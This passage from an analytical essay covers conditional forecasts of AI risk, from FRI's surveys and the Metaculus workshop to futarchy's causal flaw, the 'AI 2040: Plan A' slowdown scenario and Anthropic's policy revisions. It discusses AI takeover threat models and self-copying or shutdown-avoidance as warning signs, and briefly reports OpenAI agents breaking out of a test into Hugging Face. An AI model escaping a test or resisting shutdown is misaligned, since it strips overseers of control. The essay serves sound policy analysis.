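The rankings are fragile because no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant, and single answers produced some of the highest scores. One superforecaster gave administrative disempowerment a 0.5 percent chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent. Half of this person's estimated extinction risk therefore depended on that event, and the question scored 25 percent for them. Without that answer, the question's average score among the superforecasters would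 fall from 3.6 to about 0.5 percent.

McCaslin and colleagues also asked the superforecasters to rate ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions in this comparison scored as more informative than all ten. Among questions about 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, and the difference was statistically significant. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that result could more easily be due to chance. A popular question about language models playing chess had a score that rounded to 0.00.

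The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sites because FRI chose their questions for popularity but picked most of its own 13 after a first round of ratings. It also included two questions drawn at random from the lower-scoring half of that round. The two scored 0.02 and 0.26 percent, within the range of the site questions, the highest of which scored 0.28. Sorting questions by their value may matter as much as interviewing experts, though two questions are weak evidence. The sorting was also unreliable, since FRI initially eliminated the question about a million deaths, which scored highest after the researchers put it back.

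### Whether anyone updated as they had said

People can be wrong about how an event would change their beliefs. Someone may say that an event would triple their estimate of the risk, then find reasons to dismiss the event when it happens. Nobody knows yet whether FRI's participants will update as they said. The earliest questions in the main survey resolve in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that researchers could survey the participants again then. One of the 75 questions, about milestones such as AI writing commercial apps alone, was due to resolve in 2026, but the main survey did not include it.

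In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction for all 16 combinations of four leading indicators. They put the risk at 10.7 times their current average if all four happened and 0.3 times if none did. That average had risen. One person had gone from 0.1 to 0.4 percent since July 2023 and another from 1 to 4.2 percent, although the indicators' deadlines were still years away.

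McCaslin and colleagues suggest that these two people may have reacted to recent events or to the study's exercise of thinking through scenarios. If it was the exercise, they may have come to find a future more likely because they had imagined it in detail, as Tetlock's experts on Canada did.

Since August 2024, anyone has been able to forecast the extinction question, four of the indicators and the links between them on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). This should eventually provide larger samples, but the extinction question runs until 2100, and nobody could score it if humans went extinct.

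### A disagreement that 2030 will not settle

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents worked together to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, read, argued and made forecasts. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

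The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 percent at the start to 20 percent at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's case well.

The participants looked for "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change their views. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI expected the answer to close the gap between a typical pair of opponents by 1.2 points out of 22.7, or about 5 percent. Economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes.

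Sceptics start with such low estimates that the two groups are unlikely to converge much. Bad news that raised a sceptic's estimate tenfold, from 0.12 to 1.2 percent, would still leave it nearly 19 points below the concerned group's. Good news would have to reduce the concerned group's estimates by a similar factor to bring the groups together, and no single finding by 2030 is likely to do that. Several findings together might do more, but FRI did not ask how the cruxes were related, so it doesn't know how people would respond to a combination.

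The groups were closer about the more distant future. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of severe harm to humanity from AI, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the way that more intelligent species, such as humans, have driven others extinct. Officials who wait for the 2030 evidence will probably find that it hasn't settled the argument.

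### The Metaculus workshop

FRI's trees connect events to a risk, but few of those events are policies. In May 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI, held a workshop to include policies among the events. Will Aldred's report for Metaculus (2023) describes the method, which resembles the one Scoblic and Tetlock had proposed.

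The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030. In one, society enforces a limit on AI at roughly the level of GPT-5. In another, an international body controls a single superintelligent system. In the third, companies and AI systems gradually take over decisions until the human population starts to fall without most people noticing. In the last, a company's secret attempt to build self-improving AI ends in human extinction. Experts named developments that would push the world towards each scenario, and the organisers turned the most important ones into questions about incidents, policies and their results. About 20 people took part, and five or six answered a typical question.

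The participants gave the United States a 30 percent chance of limiting the compute used for training by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, and a 10 percent chance otherwise. They thought such a catastrophe 80 percent likely by 2030, but they defined it loosely, as a disaster that prompts a public statement of concern from a senior official of a major power.

Other forecasts were conditional on a policy. The participants gave a 90 percent probability that AI agents built on language models would improve themselves if nothing stopped them, and 67 percent if the government restricted the agents' access to the models through software interfaces (APIs). Aldred concluded that anyone worried about such agents might do a lot of good by making the restriction more likely.

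The workshop's other figures cast doubt on that conclusion. The participants gave API restrictions a 7 percent chance by 2027, and gave a 5 percent chance to API restrictions together with a ban on exporting powerful models. If both policies were in place, the chance of self-improvement was 60 percent. Of the 7 points for API restrictions, then, 5 come from futures that also have export controls. The chance of self-improvement under API restrictions alone must be:

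(0.07 × 0.67 − 0.05 × 0.60) ÷ 0.02 = 0.845

On these figures, API restrictions alone are associated with a drop from 90 to about 85 percent, rather than to 67. Each number is the median answer of a handful of people, so the 85 is only illustrative. But it shows that a forecast conditional on one policy can include the benefit of another that tends to accompany it.

Some of the less likely events happened soon afterwards. The participants gave a 15 percent chance that the government would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered this in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. They also gave a 45 percent chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4 by 2027, and DeepSeek did so with R1 two years early.

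### Forecasts for slower and faster AI progress

More recent surveys have used the pace of AI progress as the condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. In its moderate scenario for 2030, AI can complete coding tasks that take a person five days. In its rapid scenario, AI outperforms every software engineer and can run a company as well as a competent chief executive.

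The economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance and the rapid one 14 percent, which leaves 39 percent for slow progress. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives their median growth forecasts for each scenario, and InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives the share of American adults in the labour force:

| AI progress by 2030 | Probability | Annual growth by 2050 | In the labour force in 2050 |
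|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 2.0% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47% | 2.8% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 2.6% | 57.6% |
| Economists' unconditional forecast | | 2.5% | 58% |

The last two rows nearly agree, which is reassuring, though medians don't have to average out exactly. A finance ministry that comes to expect rapid progress can use the third row instead of commissioning a new survey.

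It would still have to decide which experts to believe. In the rapid scenario, the median AI expert expected growth of 5.3 percent by 2050, compared with the economists' 3.5 percent. According to the full paper, experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. In terms of the total-probability formula, they disagree more about the conditional forecasts than about the condition's probability, so watching AI's progress alone will not settle the dispute.

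The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) expert panel answered a similar question about catastrophe in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median probability of 2 percent that AI will cause a catastrophe killing over 10 percent of the world's people by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid. FRI says that such scenarios help to "partially identify the additional risk posed by rapid near-term AI progress". They do so only partially because competition between companies and government inaction could both speed up progress and make a catastrophe more likely at any speed. Slowing AI down would therefore not necessarily reduce the risk from 10 percent to 2 percent.

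### When regulation follows an incident

The same difficulty affects every conditional forecast about a policy. P(catastrophe | regulation) is the chance of a catastrophe in futures where regulation happens, but a minister wants to know how regulating would change the chance of a catastrophe. The two differ when whatever leads to regulation also affects the danger.

Suppose an alarming incident has a 30 percent chance of happening, and would reveal that AI is more dangerous than people had hoped. It would also make regulation much more likely. Regulation halves the risk of catastrophe whether or not there has been an incident. All the numbers are invented:

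| | Incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the government regulates | 70% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe with regulation | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of catastrophe without regulation | 20% | 4% |

Regulation follows an incident in 21 percent of futures and comes without one in 7 percent, so its total chance is 28 percent. The forecasts are then:

P(catastrophe | regulation) = (0.21 × 0.10 + 0.07 × 0.02) ÷ 0.28 = 8%

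P(catastrophe | no regulation) = (0.09 × 0.20 + 0.63 × 0.04) ÷ 0.72 = 6%

Both forecasts are correct, but regulation lowers the risk of a catastrophe. If the government always regulated, the risk would be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2, or 4.4 percent, and if it never did, 8.8 percent. The forecast is higher with regulation because three quarters of the futures with regulation also have an incident, and the danger that prompted the regulation raises the risk in those futures.

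Forecasters can correct for this by giving separate forecasts for futures with and without an incident, as in the table, but only if they have thought of the incident. The workshop's figures for compute limits suggest that its participants expected regulation to follow alarm.

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) nearly doubled their estimate of extinction risk when they assumed that administrative disempowerment would happen by 2030. In a comment on FRI's summary, Aldred asked why, since a warning might also frighten governments into acting. The researchers replied that only a few experts had answered, and that this kind of harm might not provoke much of a response. They also said that in the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's estimate would fall after a series of incidents in which AI killed many people or did great damage, mostly for the reason Aldred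 gave. An incident can be evidence that AI is dangerous while also prompting action that reduces the danger, and a conditional forecast combines both effects. McCaslin and colleagues did not limit their trees to causal links, which is reasonable for choosing warning signs but makes the trees a poor guide to which events to bring about.

### Betting on conditions

Conditional prediction markets have the same problem, and people have argued about it for years. Traders in these markets buy contracts that pay $1 if an outcome happens, and they get their money back if the condition isn't met. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that organisations could use such markets to inform decisions. A company could compare the share price traders expect if it fires its chief executive with the price they expect if it doesn't. Hanson calls government by this method "futarchy".

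The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that the prices reflect correlation, not causation. Suppose traders bet on whether there will be a nuclear war if the American president imposes a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The price will reflect both the danger of the zone itself and the danger of other risks that a president who imposed one would probably be inclined to take.

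Letting the market make the decision does not remove the problem. In Dynomight's example, traders bet on two coins, and the organiser flips whichever has the higher price. Coin A has a 60 percent chance of heads. Coin B either always lands heads, which is 59 percent likely, or always lands tails. A is the better choice, but traders who expect someone to find out the truth about B will pay more for B, because they can hardly lose at any price below $1. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and they will win. If it always lands tails, its price will fall, the organiser will not flip it and they will get their money back.

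Another blogger, Bolton Bailey, set up this bet with real traders and revealed what kind of coin B was a day before the market closed. Before the reveal, traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout scheme can fix this. When the organiser cancels a bet, nobody sees what would have happened, so two traders who disagree only about the cancelled cases have no reason to bet differently.

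Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the prices were biased but says the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. By the time Bailey's market closed, the information was out and the prices were right. An organisation can avoid the bias by announcing when it will decide, acting on the prices immediately and letting insiders trade. If it doesn't know when it will decide, it can hold a market before each possible date, with waiting as one of the options.

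This seems a good answer for a company's board. Governments deciding on AI policy are in a worse position. They deliberate for months, receive secret briefings and react to events, so they nearly always learn something new between the forecast and the decision.

Randomising the decision is a more general remedy. If a coin flip decided whether the government regulated, regulation would no longer be evidence of an incident. In the invented example, the forecasts conditional on each result of the flip would be 4.4 and 8.8 percent, and the difference between them would be the true effect of regulation. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* suggests a version that randomises fewer decisions, in which an organisation randomly rejects about 5 percent of the changes it would have accepted. A commenter replied that traders would also have to bet specifically on the random cases. That seems right, because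 otherwise the random rejections would be mixed with proposals rejected for good reasons.

Random choice also encourages traders to forecast honestly. If a decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast, a trader can misrepresent another option without penalty, because nobody will test it. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains how giving every option some chance of selection restores the incentive to be honest. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies the idea to choosing which scientific studies to repeat. If a study has a 5 percent chance of selection, the organisers multiply its payouts by 20, so traders have as much reason to forecast it carefully as if selection were certain.

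Randomising means that the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option that everyone expects to be worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) calls this an inefficiency and proposes scoring forecasters on observable stand-ins for the consequences, so that the choice need not be random. A regulator could reasonably pick at random which AI companies to inspect, and learn something from it. But no parliament will decide at random whether to ban large training runs, and a ban that happens once provides only one result. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* points out that randomising works only for people who agree to it. Someone who fears that Apple will sue them can't make Apple decide at random, and British officials can't make Washington or Beijing randomise their decisions either.

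Surveys can borrow the idea by asking forecasters to imagine that a coin flip decides whether the policy passes. FRI did something similar when it surveyed economists about six policies, each "implemented in isolation". In the rapid scenario, the economists expected job retraining to raise labour force participation by one percentage point, and a universal basic income to reduce it by two. Ministers need estimates of effects like these, but nobody will be able to score them properly, because no government will adopt the policies by lottery.

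### Rare branches, inconsistent answers and unlisted conditions

Even when causation doesn't matter, conditional forecasts are harder to make and test than ordinary ones. We can score a forecast for a branch only if that branch happens. The superforecasters gave a 6 percent chance of a yes on the question about a million deaths, so they would need about 17 such questions to expect one yes. Each added indicator also doubles the number of branches, and most branches soon become too unlikely for anyone to have relevant experience.

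People also give answers that can't all be true. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent, the chance of an incident at 20 percent and the risk after an incident at 10 percent. The incident branch alone contributes 0.2 × 10 percent, or 2 percent, which is more than the total. FRI's forecasters often made this mistake at first, and the survey software flagged it and prompted them to revise. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and McCaslin and colleagues say there is little evidence on how accurate people's conditional forecasts are.

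The wording of a condition can also exclude the event that matters. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended access by foreign nationals to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI did not count this because the models were already public. A planner using the question as a trigger for reconsidering a plan would therefore not have been prompted to do so.

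## AI plans that rest on political premises: AI 2040 and companies' safety frameworks

The American government's decision to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was political, and even a carefully worded forecasting question had not covered it. Some AI plans depend on political decisions throughout. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, requires the United States and China to agree on a slowdown. AI companies' safety frameworks, in which a company promises safeguards before its models become dangerous, work best if rivals or regulators hold everyone to the same standard.

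### How Plan A is supposed to work

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, in the launch post for *AI 2040*. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the two governments delay it until 2040. The scenario's website, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, adds that the effects of adopting Plan A are predictions. Plan A is therefore a conditional forecast whose condition its authors want to bring about.

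Hamamoto (2026) summarises the story and its supplements in *What Is AI 2040?*. In 2029 a new American president proposes a deal and China accepts. Owners of large data centres and chip factories declare what they have bought and sold, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute. Research restarts in 2030, but in public, so that anyone can see how companies train their models. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In 2035 AI matches the top experts in every field, and governments pause again while researchers learn how to make it trustworthy. They resume development towards superintelligence in 2040.

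AI 2040 is written as a story because its authors think most AI proposals fail when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed, a test they call "scenario scrutiny". Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he would like to go further and hold war games, in which somebody tries to break the plan. He gave the example of Japan's preparations for the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one game, the officer playing the Americans ambushed the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result on the false premise that the Americans did not know the fleet was coming.

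### The premises and the fallbacks

Plan A's authors have been unusually open about what they take for granted. The table draws on Hamamoto's summary and on a list of open problems by the project's leader, Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*:

| Premise | What the authors propose if it fails |
|---|---|
| Nobody fully automates AI research before the 2029 deal | Act sooner, starting with domestic regulation |
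| The United States and China both want a deal | Regulate American companies alone, or at least have the leading company spend part of its lead on safety |
| Inspectors can find nearly all AI chips | Offer amnesty and cash to owners who come forward |
| Companies can stop thieves from stealing their models | Stay paused until they can |
| Limiting large experiments slows algorithmic progress | Limit total compute instead |
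| Governments can agree on which research is too dangerous | Bargain case by case, with the evidence in public |
| The deal lasts until researchers can make AI safe | Destroy the data centres built under it |

A reader of the launch post noticed a premise missing from this list, which is that AI companies stay private. He argued that a president might take over the companies if voters come to fear AI as much as they do in the story.

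The authors also compared Plan A with four main alternatives. One of them, Plan S, halts frontier development indefinitely. The authors think it might be better than Plan A but expect a shutdown deal to collapse within about a decade. Hamamoto reports their estimates for the others, including a variant of Plan C:

| Plan | What the United States does | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that this plan is the one that happens |
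|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees on a verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Regulates its own companies | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

The times and the chances of avoiding a takeover are Eli Lifland's median estimates, assuming the country attempts each plan from early 2029. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. The last column gives the range of estimates from five of the authors.

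The 3 to 15 percent estimate for Plan A combines whether Washington offers a deal with whether Beijing accepts it and both sides then keep to it. The president chooses whether to make an offer, so a low probability of an offer is not a reason to withhold one. Beijing's acceptance and both sides' compliance are real premises. To decide whether to offer a deal, a president would need the probability that Beijing would accept if offered one.

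*AI 2040* gives the deal roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 6 percent a year. The deal would then have about a two in three chance of surviving the six years until the pause in 2035, and roughly an even chance of surviving until 2040.

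Taken together, this estimate and Lifland's 72 percent imply that a failed deal would leave the world safer than if there had never been one. Even if every deal that holds prevents a takeover, that accounts for only 52 of the 72 points. The other 20 must come from the 48 percent of cases in which the deal fails, so the chance of avoiding a takeover after a failure must be at least 20 ÷ 48, or about 42 percent, well above the 25 percent for an ordinary race. A seriously impaired deal may still do some good, and the years of safety research would not be lost. But one of the authors' critics argues that a broken deal could leave the world less safe than no deal at all.

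### What happens if the deal breaks

That critic, Tom Davidson, built the successor to Cotra's model. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he points out that Plan A holds back algorithms while companies keep building data centres, so compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He says Plan A's authors think each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion could take less than a day.

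The authors give different figures for this effect. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times the compute might make research three times as fast, while Larsen's best guess is that a tenth of the compute makes it six times slower. With a hundred times the compute, a year of research would take about six weeks on Kokotajlo's figure and ten days on Larsen's, leaving governments very little time in either case.

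The plan proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can switch off the other's new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, the United States builds its centres in Mongolia and China builds its in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal breaks down, both sides lose the new machines and return to roughly the compute they had before. Kokotajlo calls this a fail-safe and hopes it would be less likely than missile strikes to start a world war.

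Davidson doubts that anyone would use the option to destroy a rival's data centres. Under nuclear deterrence, a country does not attack because its rival would retaliate. By the same reasoning, China has reason not to destroy American data centres, because it would then lose its own. It would also end up worse off relative to America. In the plan, China has 20 percent of world compute and America has 35 percent, but the stocks that survive in storage would be split 8 to 80 in America's favour. And because a country that cheated could quickly rebuild, the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy.

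He leans towards limiting hardware first and letting algorithms improve slowly, partly because a government that changes its mind can add data centres much more easily than it can persuade people to demolish them. The drawback is that large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small, efficient ones that do not. The authors evidently take the objection seriously, since Larsen has since listed a compute-limiting version of Plan A as worth working out. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also rates a breakdown as a bigger and more neglected risk than secret AI projects.

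### Whether there is a deal to be made

Friedman objects that the United States and China could fear the same disaster and still find no terms both would accept. Plan A offers China public algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. Inspectors can detect violations, but they can't give a country a reason to comply. Friedman concludes that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy needs.

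*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the agreement has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until China gives in. Countries that can cripple each other's economies would surely want to know the rules beforehand. The evidence that a rival has begun an intelligence explosion might also come from a panel of experts who disagree, which would be less clear than a missile launch detected by radar. The critic also doubts that China, which leads in robots, batteries and electricity, will believe that an eight-month American lead threatens its survival.

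One author replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author argued that even loose bargaining, with the facts public, is better than a secret race, and that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal but the United States would have more. This is a fair point about the incentive to negotiate, but it does not help with the terms. Larsen concedes that the team is "much more knowledgeable about AI than the politics of AI" and asks for research on how the Chinese Communist Party would view such a deal.

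Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. This seems the better way to start, since each step would show whether the next is possible. But it would be slow, and Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that there was about a 50 percent chance that AI would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028, before the president who signs the deal would take office.

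### If-then commitments

AI companies' safety frameworks don't require a forecast of when AI will reach a given capability. Holden Karnofsky, who defended Cotra's model and now works at Anthropic, described their central rule in a passage quoted in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If necessary, the company delays the model until the mitigations are in place. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 can sign the same commitment, because it takes effect only when a model has capability X.

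Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was the first prominent example. A model reaches one of its thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make a biological or similar weapon. Before releasing such a model, the company must have "ASL-3" safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model.

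The form still has premises. The company must be able to tell when a model crosses a threshold, and it must be able to build the safeguards in time. It must also be willing to bear the cost if rivals carry on without them, unless a government makes everyone comply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the policy's revisions, and most of them changed at least one of these premises:

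| Version | Main change | Premise affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promises to pause training if safeguards fall behind | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Relies more on overall judgement than on fixed tests, and says safeguards might be lowered if a rival crosses a threshold without them | Measurement, rivals |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a higher weapons threshold and splits the one for AI research in two | Measurement |
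| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders | Safeguards ready in time |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause and turns some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry | Rivals, regulation, measurement |

The measurement premise was the first to fail in practice. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but it applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule this out. This was cautious, but eight days earlier the company had narrowed what those safeguards had to achieve.

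Version 3.0 went much further. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because if it paused alone, it might fall behind less careful developers. The safeguards that became recommendations include RAND's Security Level 4, a demanding standard for protecting models from theft. Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place. It added regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger, and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

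In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gives up some of its hopes for the other premises. Tests of dangerous abilities had often given ambiguous results, which made it harder to persuade others of the risk, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

Critics thought Anthropic was breaking its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists the commitments he says it abandoned, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky, who argued for the change, answers in his post on the new policy that Anthropic could always revise the RSP, and had always warned in the text that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He admits that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

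Both are partly right. The warning was in the policy, and Karnofsky had earlier raised the possibility that only responsible companies would keep if-then commitments. So Anthropic had foreseen that the premise might fail. But it had put the promise to pause in the main policy and the exception in less prominent text, much as people repeated Cotra's 2050 estimate without her assumptions. Anthropic also never specified how far behind rivals' safeguards would have to fall before the promise lapsed, so nobody outside the company could check whether the condition had been met.

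Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still contains a narrower promise in its appendix on competitors. Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Because the top American companies are so close together, it may seldom be clear that Anthropic leads, and a company with a short lead could not delay for long.

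### The politics of 2026

Less than three weeks after *AI 2040* came out, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Kokotajlo says that OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. News also came in July that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By early August, Kokotajlo had raised his probability of Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and cut that of Plan D from 30 to 20 percent.

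Seven of the ten points that left Plan D therefore went to something other than Plan A. Suppose they went to plans with a 45 percent chance of avoiding a takeover. On Lifland's figures, moving three points from Plan D to Plan A adds 3 × 0.47, or 1.4 points, to the overall chance of avoiding one, and moving the other seven adds 7 × 0.20, which is also 1.4. On that assumption, the summer's shift toward modest regulation improved the overall chance about as much as the shift toward Plan A's grand bargain.

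The scenario did not include this. Before the 2029 deal, its Congress passes only a transparency law that changes little. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he regretted writing it that way, because he now thinks China is more likely to agree to a deal once the United States has regulated its own companies. Lifland and colleagues make the same argument and add that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less to copy. They published their first domestic proposals within four weeks of the scenario's release.

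On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses the commitments that he and the leaders of OpenAI and other companies then made. With these commitments, the safety frameworks' missing premise about rivals began to come true, seven months after Anthropic had stopped relying on it.

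In November Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls the wait a "speed limit" and notes that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Lifland and colleagues had suggested a similar rule in August that would let only models at least nine months old automate AI research.

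The total delay depends heavily on the length of each wait. If there are four generations of models between automated coding and superintelligence (an invented number) and the waits add up, waits of 14 days add eight weeks, waits of 60 to 90 days add 8 to 12 months, and waits of nine months add three years. Amodei's rule would turn Plan D's one year into nearly two, a little slower than Plan C+ but much faster than Plan A's six years. Amodei opposes a general pause.

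The Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. The suit hurts the safety frameworks most. Anthropic says that some safeguards make sense only if rivals adopt them too, but companies that coordinate to meet that condition may now have to defend themselves in court. Amodei had foreseen this risk and asked the government for a narrow waiver. Plan A is less exposed because governments would impose the slowdown by law.

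**President Trump.** Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The last statement counts against Amodei's law and any early version of Plan A. The scenario leaves the deal to whoever wins the 2028 election, which partly avoids the problem, but only if AI research is not automated first.

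The premise about regulation has held up better in the states than at the federal level. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a federal body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but lets them change those frameworks if they explain why. It would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

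### Forecasting politics or preparing for it

Some political premises can be forecast quite well because they follow a calendar. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. Others have a rough base rate. Hamamoto reports that Scott Alexander draws a comparison with arms control, where the START treaties between Washington and Moscow limited nuclear weapons for decades but the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. These precedents differ too much to give a narrow estimate, and Larsen wants a more serious study of them.

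A few leaders will make the decisions that matter most to Plan A, and there is little evidence that anyone can forecast such decisions years ahead. Five authors who had worked on the same scenario for a year gave probabilities for Plan A that differ by a factor of five. Anyone who had revised a forecast after each of Trump's statements would have changed direction repeatedly in under ten weeks. Forecasting is more promising for short-term questions, such as whether Congress will pass a testing requirement by a given date.

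For the rest, preparation makes more sense, because political will can appear faster than anyone can build the tools to act on it. Friedman notes that the scenario goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years, although the project's own assessment found that much of the core work on inspection had not started or was behind schedule. The slow work has to start early, as with the land for a new Thames barrier. Tracking chips, developing inspection methods and hiring technical staff would help with Plan A, Plan S or a narrower treaty, and some of this work would also help with domestic regulation.

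However, preparation could put privacy at risk, because equipment that lets inspectors check how people use AI could also let a government read almost everything that people do with it. The critic who asked whether Plan A was a deal points out that the plan would eventually guarantee that no records are kept on 100,000 chips' worth of computing, but would leave 100 billion chips' worth without that protection. The author who replied said that Plan A would still work if a much larger share of computing were private. A government that builds the inspection system early could choose that version, but it could not guarantee that its successors would keep it.
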